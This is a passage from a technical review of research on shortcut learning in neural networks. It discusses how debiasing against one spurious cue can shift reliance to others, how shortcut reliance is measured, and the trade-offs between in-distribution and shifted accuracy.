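| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

The two drops for standard training add up to 26.5 points, but accuracy falls by 69.2 points when both cues mislead at once. When only one cue misleads, the other keeps many predictions correct. Testing only the background would therefore greatly underestimate how much the network depends on cues.

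Debiasing against one cue made the network rely more on the other. When the method used only background labels, the background drop shrank from about 15 points to 4, but the object drop grew from about 11 to 27. Li and colleagues point out that worst-group accuracy hides this because it covers only the pictures in which both cues mislead. That accuracy rose from 28.4% to 39.5%, a real improvement on the hardest pictures, but the network became much worse at pictures in which only the object was misleading.

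Some debiasing methods use no cue labels and instead infer which examples are conflicting from the mistakes of a briefly trained network. On UrbanCars, the result depended on how long that network was trained. After one pass over the data, its answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Using the one-pass network, JTT, one of these methods, reduced the background drop to 8.1 points but increased the object drop to 13.3. Using the two-pass network, it increased the background drop to 23.3 points and reduced the object drop to 5.3.

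Li and colleagues also found a cue that nobody had planted. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet's training data have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of those in the validation data do. They created a test set, ImageNet-W, by adding a similar watermark to every validation picture. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

Only part of that drop can come from the watermark acting as a sign for "carton". The average probability that the network gave to "carton" rose by just 7.6 points, so the watermark probably also made the pictures harder to recognise, for instance by covering part of the object. The carton pictures are better evidence that the network relied on the watermark, because accuracy on them rose by 40 points when it was added, which clutter alone would not cause.

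The evidence that fixing one shortcut worsens others is weaker for ImageNet than for UrbanCars. For example, training on pictures with altered textures increased the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so this is a difference of three pictures. The other increases were often a fraction of a point. Li and colleagues' method, which trains separate final layers for different cues, reduced the UrbanCars drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but its users have to specify the kinds of cue in advance.

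### Moving from a known cue to a hidden one

Language models can make the same switch. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six tasks, three with number sequences and three with sentences, and planted two cues in each. In one of the sentence tasks, the model decides whether two sentences that differ in one word mean the same, as with "sickness" and "illness". The known cue is whether the verb is "like", which goes with one answer, or "love", which goes with the other. The hidden cue is whether the two sentences begin with the same phrase, such as "What we think". They debiased the language model BERT against only the known cue.

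Reliance here is the share of predictions that agree with a cue when the cue carries no information about the label, so 0.5 means no reliance. The table shows results for reweighting, which gives less weight to training examples that can be classified correctly from the known cue alone. Accuracy is measured on examples that contain neither cue.

| Task | Known cue, before → after | Hidden cue, before → after | Accuracy (%), before → after |
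|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 0.986 → 0.501 | 0.534 → 0.590 | 94.5 → 94.0 |
| Compare two sums | 0.978 → 0.499 | 0.606 → 0.904 | 83.0 → 80.1 |
| Synonym or antonym | 0.902 → 0.486 | 0.750 → 0.999 | 67.6 → 67.1 |
| Resolve a pronoun | 0.924 → 0.474 | 0.727 → 1.000 | 50.2 → 51.1 |

A test of the known cue alone would show complete success on every row. But in the last two rows, the model had come to follow the hidden cue almost perfectly and was no better at the task. The switch was strongest where the task was hard. BERT could learn to compare two numbers, so it had an alternative once the known cue stopped helping. It never learned to resolve the pronouns, so in that task it could use only the hidden cue.

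Ravichander and colleagues say that debiasing "consistently" increased reliance on the hidden cue, but this holds for only two of their three methods. The third, confidence regularisation, trains the model to be less confident on examples that the known cue solves. It increased reliance on the hidden cue in three tasks and reduced it in the other three. The experiments are also deliberately artificial, with exactly two cues and a debiasing procedure that uses knowledge of one of them. They show that debiasing can shift reliance to a hidden cue, but not how often this happens in ordinary datasets, which is hard to measure because the hidden cues there are unknown.

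In a second experiment, the data contained only the known cue. All three methods largely removed its influence, but accuracy on the pronoun task stayed near 50%, since removing a shortcut doesn't give a model an ability it lacks.

### Outside datasets that share the cue

Researchers often test a debiased model on a dataset from another source, hoping that its cues will differ from those in the training data. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) checked whether they do in question answering. Their models were trained on SQuAD, in which the answer to each question is a stretch of words in an accompanying text. They examined seven possible cues, such as whether the answer is near words from the question or in one of the text's first sentences.

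To measure reliance on one cue, they score every test question for it (for instance, by counting the words between the answer and the nearest question word) and split the questions into two groups at a threshold score. They draw 100 random samples of 800 questions from each group and calculate the model's accuracy on each sample. Reliance is the distance between the low end of the better group's accuracy range and the high end of the worse group's, or zero if the ranges overlap. They choose the threshold that makes this distance largest. Because the measure counts only the gap between the ranges, it is smaller than the simple difference in accuracy, and a cue must affect accuracy substantially to score above zero.

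Some questions are harder for everyone, so Mikula and colleagues applied the same measure to people. Three annotators had answered each validation question, so their answers could be scored against one another. Answer length was the only cue for which people did noticeably worse on one half of the questions than on the other, and most models showed about the same difference. Without that comparison, the researchers might have mistaken ordinary difficulty for reliance on a shortcut.

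They then debiased BERT against the cues one at a time, and compared each change in reliance with the change in F1 (here, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) on three outside datasets. Outside scores often rose when reliance rose, and fell when it fell:

- Confidence regularisation against the "near question words" cue raised F1 on the outside datasets by an average of 2.8 points, and by 7.5 on Natural Questions, but reliance on the cue *increased* by 1.1 points.
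- A method called LearnedMixin, which trains the model alongside a second model that knows only the cue, reduced reliance the most on average. It lowered outside F1 by an average of 5.3 points.
- Simply repeating examples from the rarer half reduced reliance on every cue, and outside F1 changed by an average of −0.45 points.

Lower reliance on the targeted cue therefore can't explain the gains on outside data. Mikula and colleagues suspect that the outside datasets contain the same cues, which would help a model that uses them do well there too. To test this, they trained a larger model on each outside dataset and used SQuAD questions to measure its reliance on the cues. At least one of these models had learned each cue that models learn from SQuAD, and the one trained on TriviaQA relied on all of them more than the SQuAD model did. The exception was AdversarialQA, a dataset of questions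 that people wrote to fool an existing model. Training on it reduced reliance on every cue that went beyond ordinary difficulty.

This is good evidence that the datasets share cues, but it does not establish that shared cues produced the gains from confidence regularisation. The method may have helped for another reason, such as by making predictions less overconfident in general. Either way, a higher score on outside data is not enough to conclude that a model has dropped a particular shortcut.

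### Cues inside the network

All of the measures so far are based on a model's answers. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, instead examined its internal representation, the list of numbers that the network computes from a pair of sentences before the last layer turns it into a label. They trained a *probe*, a linear classifier, to predict from those numbers alone whether the pair had a given cue, such as full word overlap.

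They scored the probe by compression. Suppose one person knows which pairs contain the cue and has to tell another person, who has only the representations. Without using the representations, this takes one bit per pair. Compression is the number of bits needed without the probe divided by the number needed with it, so 1 means the probe doesn't help, and higher values mean the cue is easier to extract.

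On MNLI, compression for word overlap was 1.9 in BERT before any training on the task, 3.2 after standard training, and between 3.6 and 4.9 in the eight debiased models. The cue was therefore easier to find inside the debiased models than in the one with standard training, even though their answers depended on it less. On HANS pairs with word overlap but no entailment, the debiased models scored 53% to 75%, compared with 39% for standard training.

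Mendelson and Belinkov report a positive correlation between improvement on the biased test and ease of extraction in six of seven combinations of cue and dataset. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and none is significant at the 5% level on its own. In a more convincing experiment with a single debiasing method, they increased the strength of the debiasing in steps, and compression increased too. On SNLI, however, two debiased models had lower compression than the standard model and still did better on HANS.

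These results don't contradict a smaller accuracy gap, because a network can represent something without basing its answer on it. As a minimal example, suppose that the representation consists of two numbers, *t* for the task and *b* for the cue, and that the last layer computes

$$\text{score} = w_t\,t + w_b\,b.$$

If *w<sub>b</sub>* is zero, the cue has no effect on the answer, however easily a probe can read *b*. The accuracy gap depends on *w<sub>b</sub>*, while compression depends on how clearly the model encodes *b*. Encoding the cue may even be useful, since a model that detects full word overlap could then give more weight to word order. Mendelson and Belinkov say that easier extraction is not necessarily bad, and Ravichander and colleagues say they study behaviour instead of probes because encoding information is different from using it.

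The probe does matter to anyone who plans to reuse the network. If someone later retrains the last layer on data in which the cue predicts the label, *w<sub>b</sub>* can grow again, and this should be easy if the network encodes the cue clearly. Mendelson and Belinkov didn't run this experiment, but the prediction fits their conclusion that the methods they tested make answers less biased but are a poor way to get unbiased representations.

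### Changing only the cue

The most direct way to test reliance is to change only the cue in an input and see whether the prediction changes. The share of predictions that change is the *flip rate*. Both versions of the input have the same content, as in the experiment with watermarked zebras, and measuring the flip rate doesn't require correct labels.

Flip rates also count changes that cancel out in an accuracy score. If changing the cue in 100 pictures makes 10 correct answers wrong and 6 wrong answers correct, accuracy falls by only 4 points, even though the answer depended on the cue in 16 pictures.

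The same kind of test works on behaviour other than predicting labels. *Spurious Tool Use* describes an agent trained to choose between a web search and a Python interpreter. During training, the factual questions, which usually called for a search, also contained a pair of answer tags. When the researchers added the tags to a maths problem, the agent searched the web, although the problem required code. Only the tags had changed, so they must have caused the different choice.

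In ordinary text, it is hard to remove a cue without changing the meaning. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses language models to do this. One model proposes surface patterns, each with a short piece of code that detects it in a sentence pair, and statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label. Another model then rewrites sentence pairs to remove a pattern. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a further model checks that the relationship between the two sentences has not changed. If the rewriting significantly lowers the probability that the classifier gives to the label the pattern predicts, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier uses the pattern.

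Rewriting examples to remove a pattern separates cues that exist in the data from cues that a model has picked up. In MNLI, for example, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but that doesn't show that a classifier trained on MNLI uses the word. BERT used nine of ten patterns that predicted a label. RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same pairs, used six and was unaffected by the patterns associated with contradiction. On a sentiment task, the classifiers used none of the patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava had found in the data, and debiasing against those patterns didn't help. If a pair contains several patterns, the rewriting normally removes them together, so some of the effect credited to one may come from another.

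Edited images have a similar problem, because cutting and pasting can change a prediction even when the new part carries no misleading cue. To control for this, *HullProbe* replaces part of a ship with the same part from a ship of another type, repeats the swap using another ship of the original type, and subtracts the second effect from the first. In a classifier for 26 real types of ship, about two-thirds of the apparent effect of swapping a part also occurred when the new part came from a ship of the original type.

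The planted-hull experiments, which found a correlation of −0.94 between flip rate and worst-group accuracy, did not apply this correction to the flip rate. The 45 configurations combined three pairs of planted hulls, five training methods and three seeds. With standard training, swapping the planted hull flipped 52% to 59% of predictions, depending on the pair. Retraining the last layer on data with equal-sized groups reduced this to 9% to 15%.

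The two measures agree closely partly because they count similar errors. There were only two labels, so swapping the hull in an aligned picture produces a conflicting picture of the same ship. If the classifier was right before the swap and its prediction flips, it has misclassified a conflicting picture, and such errors also lower worst-group accuracy. The correlation shows that the swaps work as intended, but neither measure independently confirms the other.

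In a stricter test with a hull that the classifier had never seen, the swap flipped 23% of predictions after standard training and 12% after retraining the last layer. These rates were lower than in the original test, which suggests that much of the original flip rate came from the classifier recognising the two hulls used in training.

The 26 real ship types had no planted cue, and their results are harder to interpret. After correction for the control, the hull accounted for about 46% of the classifier's sensitivity to swapped parts. None of the debiasing methods that work without group labels detectably reduced that share, though the experiment could only detect reductions of about 4 points or more. But when a ship had another type's hull, the classifier predicted the hull's type only 4.8% of the time and the original type 73% of the time. The hull usually affected the classifier's confidence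 without determining its prediction.

Swapping parts requires objects that always divide into the same few parts, so it suits ships and cars seen from the side but not most animals. The correction also assumes that pasting in a part from another type of ship does no more visual damage than pasting in one from the same type. A flip rate doesn't show whether the classifier *should* ignore the hull. The hull's shape is a legitimate clue for some types of ship, so removing all reliance on it could make the classifier worse at its real task.

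## Why removing a shortcut can lower clean accuracy

Debiasing can lower clean accuracy for two reasons. On an ordinary test set, the cue usually predicts the right label, so a model that stops using it loses useful information and may lose accuracy even if the debiasing worked perfectly. A cue-free test set doesn't contain that information, so a drop in accuracy there means that the model has become worse at the task itself.

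### A cue that beats the task feature

Suppose a classifier must choose between two equally common labels and has access to two signals. A task feature points to the right label 85% of the time, and a cue does so 95% of the time. The signals are independent given the label.

On ordinary data, the cue and the task feature disagree in 18.5% of examples. Only the cue is right in 14.25% of examples (0.95 × 0.15), and only the task feature is right in 4.25% (0.05 × 0.85). The cue is therefore right in 77% of disagreements, so the best predictor on ordinary data always follows it. The table shows accuracies as percentages. In the reversed set, the cue points to the wrong label 95% of the time.

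| Rule | Ordinary | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cue | 95 | 50 | 5 |
| Follow the task feature | 85 | 85 | 85 |

Giving up the cue lowers accuracy by 10 points on ordinary data and raises it by 35 on balanced data. No training method can avoid the 10-point loss, because a rule that ignores the cue can't do better than 85%. The loss occurs only because the cue predicts the label better than the task feature does. If the cue were right only 80% of the time, the best predictor would follow the task feature, and dropping the cue wouldn't reduce accuracy.

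A cue-free test gives a different picture of the same classifier. Let *t* and *b* be +1 or −1 depending on which label the task feature and the cue point to. A classifier that estimates probabilities correctly on ordinary data computes

$$\text{score} = 1.73\,t + 2.94\,b,$$

where the weights are the log-odds of each signal being right, ln(0.85/0.15) and ln(0.95/0.05). The score always has the same sign as *b*, so the classifier gets 50% on balanced data. But if the cue is absent and *b* is zero, the classifier falls back on the task feature and gets 85%. Perfect debiasing would leave that 85% unchanged. If it fell to 80%, the debiasing would have damaged something other than the shortcut.

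*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found a similar pattern after adding artificial cues to medical data. With an extremely strong cue, models trained in the standard way relied on it completely and did worse than chance when it was reversed. The paper also tested methods designed to handle new data sources. These methods helped significantly only when the cue was this strong, and even then they did much worse than a model trained without the cue.

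### When the two accuracies move in opposite directions

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022, revised 2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues looked for this trade-off in real data. In-distribution (ID) data is ordinary test data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data is shifted. For example, it may come from another hospital or period, or have a different mix of groups.

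They also give a linear model of how the trade-off arises. The target *y* is a number, and there are two kinds of features:

$$y = \gamma^\top x_{\text{inv}} + \epsilon, \qquad x_{\text{spu}} = y\,\mathbf{1} + \alpha^{e} \circ \eta.$$

The invariant features predict *y* equally well in both environments, ordinary and shifted, up to noise ε. Each spurious feature is a copy of *y* plus noise η, whose size α depends on the environment *e*. The model's weights come from a least-squares fit to ordinary data and stay the same in both environments.

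One feature of each kind is enough to derive when the two losses move apart. Let *y* = *x* + ε, where ε has variance σ², and let the cue be *s* = *y* + α<sub>e</sub>η, where η has variance 1. Without the cue, the best prediction is *x*, with a squared error of σ² in both environments. With the cue, the best prediction on ordinary data is

$$\hat y = x + w(s-x), \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\alpha_{\text{ord}}^2},$$

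and its squared error in environment *e* is

$$(1-w)^2\sigma^2 + w^2\alpha_e^2.$$

On ordinary data this is always less than σ², so using the cue helps. On shifted data it is greater than σ² exactly when

$$\alpha_{\text{shift}}^2 > \sigma^2 + 2\alpha_{\text{ord}}^2.$$

For example, let σ² = 1 and α²<sub>ord</sub> = 0.25. Using the cue reduces the ordinary error from 1 to 0.2. If the cue's noise variance rises to 1 on shifted data, the shifted error is 0.68, so the cue still helps even with four times the noise variance. If the variance rises to 4, the shifted error is 2.6, which is worse than the error of 1 without the cue. A cue that reverses, so that *s* = −*y* plus noise, always makes the shifted error worse. A cue that lowers the ordinary error therefore raises the shifted error only if the shift damages the cue badly.

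The 2023 revision moves the theory to an appendix and calls it obvious that such a trade-off is possible. Evidence was needed on whether the trade-off occurs outside constructed examples.

### Camelyon17 and five other datasets

The main experiment uses Camelyon17, a collection of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals. The task is to detect whether an image contains tumour tissue, and the shifted test set comes from a hospital absent from the training data. Teney and colleagues started with ten versions of an image network that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each, with each of ten new seeds and for each number of passes over the data from one to ten. This gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 standard classifiers.

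To cover a wider range of behaviour, they repeated each of the 1,000 runs with 24 last layers trained side by side, for 24,000 more classifiers. These minimised the usual classification loss plus λ = 10 times

$$\sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h),$$

where *h* is the network's representation of image *x* and *g<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th last layer. Each gradient describes which parts of the representation that layer's answer is most sensitive to. The added term is large when two layers are sensitive to the same parts, so minimising it pushes them to use different ones.

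Among the standard classifiers built on the same network, higher accuracy at the training hospitals went with lower accuracy at the new hospital in nearly all cases. The effect was small. In close-up plots for a second shifted test set, these classifiers span only about two percentage points on each axis. The diversified classifiers showed the pattern over a much wider range. As their accuracy at the training hospitals increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell, so the best classifier for the new hospital was often not the best for the training hospitals.

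This is good evidence of a trade-off in accuracy between hospitals, but nobody planted a cue in Camelyon17, so the experiment doesn't identify which shortcut is responsible. The trade-off also isn't a fixed limit, because Teney and colleagues point out that methods with extra knowledge of the task beat their best classifiers on both measures.

They then tested five other datasets without the diversifying term, using standard training and several common ways of rebalancing or mixing the training data. They ran each method with ten seeds and recorded clean and biased test accuracy after every pass through the data.

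| Data and task | Shifted measure | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts, 172 subject categories | Another period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments, toxic or not | Worst-group accuracy | Trade-off when training the whole network, minimal when training only the last layer |
| Yearbook portraits, male or female | Another period | Mostly rise together, small trade-off among the best models |
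| Hospital records, readmission or not | Another period | Mostly rise together |

Teney and colleagues count four of the five as inverse correlations, including the yearbook portraits. The portraits only partly fit that description because the trade-off affects only the most accurate models, although those are the models people are most likely to use. Teney and colleagues also acknowledge that it is difficult to estimate how common such trade-offs are.

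### Accuracy on the line

Earlier studies had mostly found the opposite. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary data. They rescaled both axes with the probit function Φ<sup>−1</sup>, which converts an accuracy to a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On many datasets, the points then fell almost exactly on a rising line.

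CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, has a second test set, CIFAR-10.2, which other researchers made by repeating the original collection process. Across 1,060 models, a straight line relating rescaled accuracy on the two test sets explained 99.7% of the variance. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4% across 162 models. Changing the type of model, its settings, the amount of training data or the training time moved a model along the line but not off it.

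Part of their explanation is a simple model with two normally distributed classes. The shift multiplies the distance between the class means by *a* and the noise by *c*, and also moves the means in a random direction. For a linear classifier in a high-dimensional space,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx \frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy}).$$

For example, doubling the noise in the blurry pictures from the previous section halves the probit from 1 to 0.5, which lowers accuracy from 84% to 69%.

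The random direction matters because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to whatever the classifier uses, so it has little effect. But when a shortcut cue reverses, the data move in a direction that standard classifiers do use. Miller and colleagues note that the line can disappear if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction, so their theory gives no reason to expect a line when a cue reverses.

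They also found exceptions in real data, including Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored between about 50% and 95% on images from a new hospital, and averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies almost never reported a falling line because they sampled too narrow a range of models. To demonstrate this, Teney and colleagues replotted their own Camelyon17 results, keeping only the standard classifiers trained for ten passes and putting all ten networks on the same plot. The falling trends disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar ordinary accuracy and very different shifted accuracy. A large 2022 study by Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same vertical pattern and no trade-off. Comparing many architectures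 doesn't necessarily solve this sampling problem, because different architectures often learn similar rules.

Choosing models by ordinary accuracy narrows the range further, since it discards models that are more robust but have lower ordinary accuracy. Teney and colleagues criticise Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) for this. In *Spawrious*, Lynch and colleagues generated pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds and changed which breeds went with which backgrounds at test time. With a small image network, the average shifted accuracy of six training methods ranged from 60.6% to 71.9%. Lynch and colleagues reported no correlation between shifted and ordinary accuracy, but all six methods had 98–99% ordinary accuracy, so the experiment was very unlikely to find one.

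Narrow sampling convincingly explains the Camelyon17 results, but not the tight lines on CIFAR-10, where Miller and colleagues did vary the length of training. Teney and colleagues expect the two accuracies to rise together on CIFAR-10 because a test set collected in the same way as the original is only a mild shift. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and differ mainly in how much less reliable the shift makes the cues.

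### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts?

A strong positive correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy, known as accuracy on the line, might mean that real shortcuts are mostly harmless, or that the test sets don't expose them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that the correlation should not occur when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined have this correlation, so they conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for judging whether removing a shortcut helps.

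An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition, which is that the cue's correlation with the label must reverse or the cue must become noisy enough. This agrees with the one-cue calculation above, where a cue that became four times as noisy still helped. The 2025 paper recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the correlations in real data.

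A benchmark may also contain harmful shifts that its average score hides. If a better model gains 4 points on three-quarters of a test set and loses 2 on the rest, its overall accuracy still rises by 2.5 points. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such losses. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each one classified correctly. An optimiser then selected a fixed-size subset on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with ordinary accuracy. They used some models to select the examples and others to test whether the correlation held.

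For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation across models was 0.86 on the full shifted set but −0.60 on a selected subset containing 77% of the images. The largest subset with a correlation below −0.3 covered about 47% of the shifted data in CivilComments, 25% in a wildlife dataset and 6% in a set of object sketches.

The correlation was also negative for models that had played no part in selecting the examples, so the result isn't just a product of choosing examples for their negative correlation. It stayed negative, though at a different strength, when those models came from other architecture families. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty doesn't explain the negative correlation.

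The results from Salaudeen and colleagues are strong evidence that an average can hide a trade-off, but weaker evidence that shortcuts cause it. If the new hospital labels some scans differently, a model that has learned the original labelling more accurately would also do worse there. The selected X-rays did differ from the full set in patients' sex and race and in some medical conditions, but Salaudeen and colleagues could not identify a specific cue.

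### How removing a cue can damage the task

In the two-signal example, the cue carries information that the task feature lacks. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a cue can increase error even when the cue carries no extra information. In the paper's linear model, the task features *z* determine both the target and the cue exactly. There are more features than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

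Suppose the target is *y* = 2*z*<sub>1</sub> + 2*z*<sub>2</sub> and the cue is *s* = *z*<sub>1</sub> + *kz*<sub>2</sub>. The only training example has *z*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *z*<sub>2</sub> = 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2.

- Without the cue, the smallest weights that fit are 2 for *z*<sub>1</sub> and 0 for *z*<sub>2</sub>. The model predicts 2*z*<sub>1</sub>.
- With the cue, the model can divide the work and give *z*<sub>1</sub> and *s* a weight of 1 each. The sum of squares falls from 4 to 2. The model predicts *z*<sub>1</sub> + *s*, which equals 2*z*<sub>1</sub> + *kz*<sub>2</sub>.

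The training data doesn't show how *z*<sub>2</sub> affects the target. The model without the cue sets this effect to zero, while the model with the cue sets it to *k*. The true effect is 2, so the cue reduces the error if *k* is between 0 and 4 and increases it if *k* is outside that range.

The general condition has the same form. Let *A* be the part of the target that depends on directions absent from the training data, *B* the corresponding part of the cue, and *w* the weight that training gives the cue. The squared error is E[*A*²] without the cue and E[(*A* − *wB*)²] with it, so keeping the cue helps when

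$$w^2\,E[B^2] < 2w\,E[AB].$$

Whether removing a cue lowers accuracy depends on how the cue and the target are related in directions that the training data doesn't cover. Balancing the data therefore doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy. Khani and Liang prove that removing the cue can increase the error even if the cue and the target are independent in both the training and the test data. The effect can also differ between groups, since the cue may be informative about one unseen direction and misleading about another.

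They tested the idea on three datasets, averaging 50 runs for each result. In the first, each input is a pair of handwritten digits, and the task is to name the left digit, which the right digit matches 90% of the time. In the second, the task is to tell whether a celebrity is wearing lipstick, and the cue is earrings. For both tasks, one network received the cue as a separate input and another did not. The third task is to detect toxic comments, with or without words for identities such as "gay" or "black". The table gives accuracy in percent, and the fifth column weights the CelebA groups equally. The last row shows a combined model, explained below.

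| Model | Digits, all | Digits match | Digits differ | CelebA, all | CelebA, group mean | Comments, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With cue | 92.7 | 96.6 | 53.4 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 90.1 |
| Without cue | 92.1 | 94.8 | 64.1 | 82.5 | 77.6 | 89.0 |
| Combined | 92.7 | 96.2 | 56.7 | 83.2 | 78.0 | 89.6 |

Removing the cue lowered ordinary accuracy by about one point or less in all three tasks. On CelebA, it raised the group mean by 4.3 points because the gains for people wearing only earrings or only lipstick outweighed the losses for the others. The drops in ordinary accuracy look more like the result of giving up a predictive cue than a loss of ability, so the experiments don't clearly demonstrate the theory's mechanism.

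The theory predicts that the loss of clean accuracy shrinks as training data cover more directions, and on the digits the gap between the two networks shrank as the training set grew. But the 10-point loss in the two-signal example would remain however much data there was, because more data of the same kind would improve the estimates of the two signals without making the task feature more reliable.

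Debiasing can also remove information the task needs, because a network's representations of the cue and the task overlap. Suppose the task signal lies along one direction in the network's representation, and debiasing deletes another direction that carries the cue. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, only √(1 − 0.6²) = 80% of the task signal remains. With equal normal noise in every direction, a feature that predicted the label correctly 85% of the time would then do so about 80% of the time, even on cue-free data.

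*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports a case in which removing a shortcut may have made classifiers worse at their actual task, detecting malicious prompts to language models. The shortcut was the dataset that a prompt came from. Deleting the directions that identified the dataset lowered accuracy on datasets held out from training by 1.75 points. Knowing the source of the training prompts should not help on a new dataset, so the drop looks like a loss of ability. The paper attributes it to overlap between the deleted directions and the ones that separate safe prompts from malicious ones.

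### Combining a standard and a robust model

Khani and Liang's combined model is designed to keep the standard model's accuracy without using the cue as an input. The standard model, which uses the cue, first labels a large set of unlabeled examples. A second model then trains without the cue on both the original and the new labels. In the linear theory, the second model makes the same predictions as the first. In the small example above, it learns the weights 2 and *k* for *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>, so changing *s* no longer affects its prediction.

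On CelebA, the combined model recovered 0.7 of the 1.0 point lost on ordinary data and kept the whole gain in the group mean. On the digits, it recovered all of the drop in ordinary accuracy but lost 7.4 of the 10.7 points gained on pairs that differ. On the comments, it recovered about half of the loss.

The digit result shows a weakness of the approach. The networks without the cue did not receive the right digit's label, but their input still included its picture. The second model can therefore learn to reconstruct the cue from the picture and copy the standard model's reliance on it. It is robust to a change in the separate input, but not to a change in the right-hand picture. The method also needs a lot of unlabeled data. The digit and CelebA experiments each used 50,000 unlabeled examples, compared with 1,000 labeled ones.

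Combining predictions can't avoid the accuracy loss from giving up an informative cue either. In the two-signal example, a mixture that follows the cue half the time and the task feature otherwise gets 90% on ordinary data, 67.5% on balanced data and 45% on reversed data. The accuracies of every other fixed mixture also lie on the straight line between those of the two original rules. Adding the models' confidence scores doesn't help, because the cue's score is always larger and decides every disagreement.

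A combined system could get 95% on ordinary data and 85% on balanced data if it used the cue only where the cue is reliable. That requires information that neither the cue nor the task feature provides, such as which hospital an image came from. The alternative is to improve the task feature. If that feature were right 96% of the time, a model that ignored the cue would be more accurate than one that relied on it, even on ordinary data.

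## The trade-off in language-understanding classifiers

Researchers often know the cue in a language dataset, such as word overlap in MNLI, and can train a weak classifier on only that cue. Several debiasing methods start with such a *cue-only model*. They use its predictions to identify training examples that can be classified correctly from the cue alone, then reduce how much the main model learns from those examples. At test time, they use only the main model.

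In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) compared three of these methods. For word overlap, their cue-only model used features such as the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first. For cues within one sentence, it used only that sentence.

### How a cue-only model changes training

Let *p<sub>j</sub>* be the probability that the main model gives to label *j*, and *b<sub>j</sub>* the probability from the cue-only model. *Product of experts* multiplies the two and rescales the result so that it sums to 1:

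$$p'_j = \frac{p_j\,b_j}{\sum_k p_k\,b_k}.$$

Training adjusts the main model so that the product *p′*, not *p*, fits the correct labels. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, set out why this should work. If the cue and the task features are independent given the label, then

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \frac{P(y \mid \text{cue})\;P(y \mid \text{task features})}{P(y)}.$$

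When the cue-only model supplies the first factor, the main model only has to learn the rest. In the two-signal example from the previous section, the best score on ordinary data was 1.73*t* + 2.94*b*. Multiplying probabilities adds log-odds, so the cue-only model contributes 2.94*b*. The main model then fits the data best by learning 1.73*t*, which does not depend on the cue.

*Learned-mixin* comes from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019), which also applied it to questions about images. It lets training decide how much the cue-only model counts for each input *x*:

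$$p'_j \propto p_j\,b_j^{\,g(x)},$$

where *g*(*x*) is a learned number. Training could set *g*(*x*) to zero everywhere, which would bring back standard training. To discourage this, the method adds a penalty *wH* to the loss, where *H* is the entropy of the rescaled *b<sup>g</sup>* (a measure of how evenly it spreads over the labels) and *w* sets the penalty's strength. Xiong and colleagues point out that the argument for product of experts no longer holds once *g* can vary.

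*Confidence regularisation*, the method that Utama and colleagues propose, does not multiply predictions. It trains a "teacher" in the standard way, reduces the teacher's confidence on examples that the cue can solve, and then trains a second network of the same design to match the result. If *β* is the probability that the cue-only model gives to the correct label and *p̂* is the teacher's prediction, the second network's target is

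$$s_j = \frac{\hat p_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k \hat p_k^{\,1-\beta}}.$$

When *β* is close to 1, the target is almost even across the labels. When *β* is 0, it equals the teacher's prediction.

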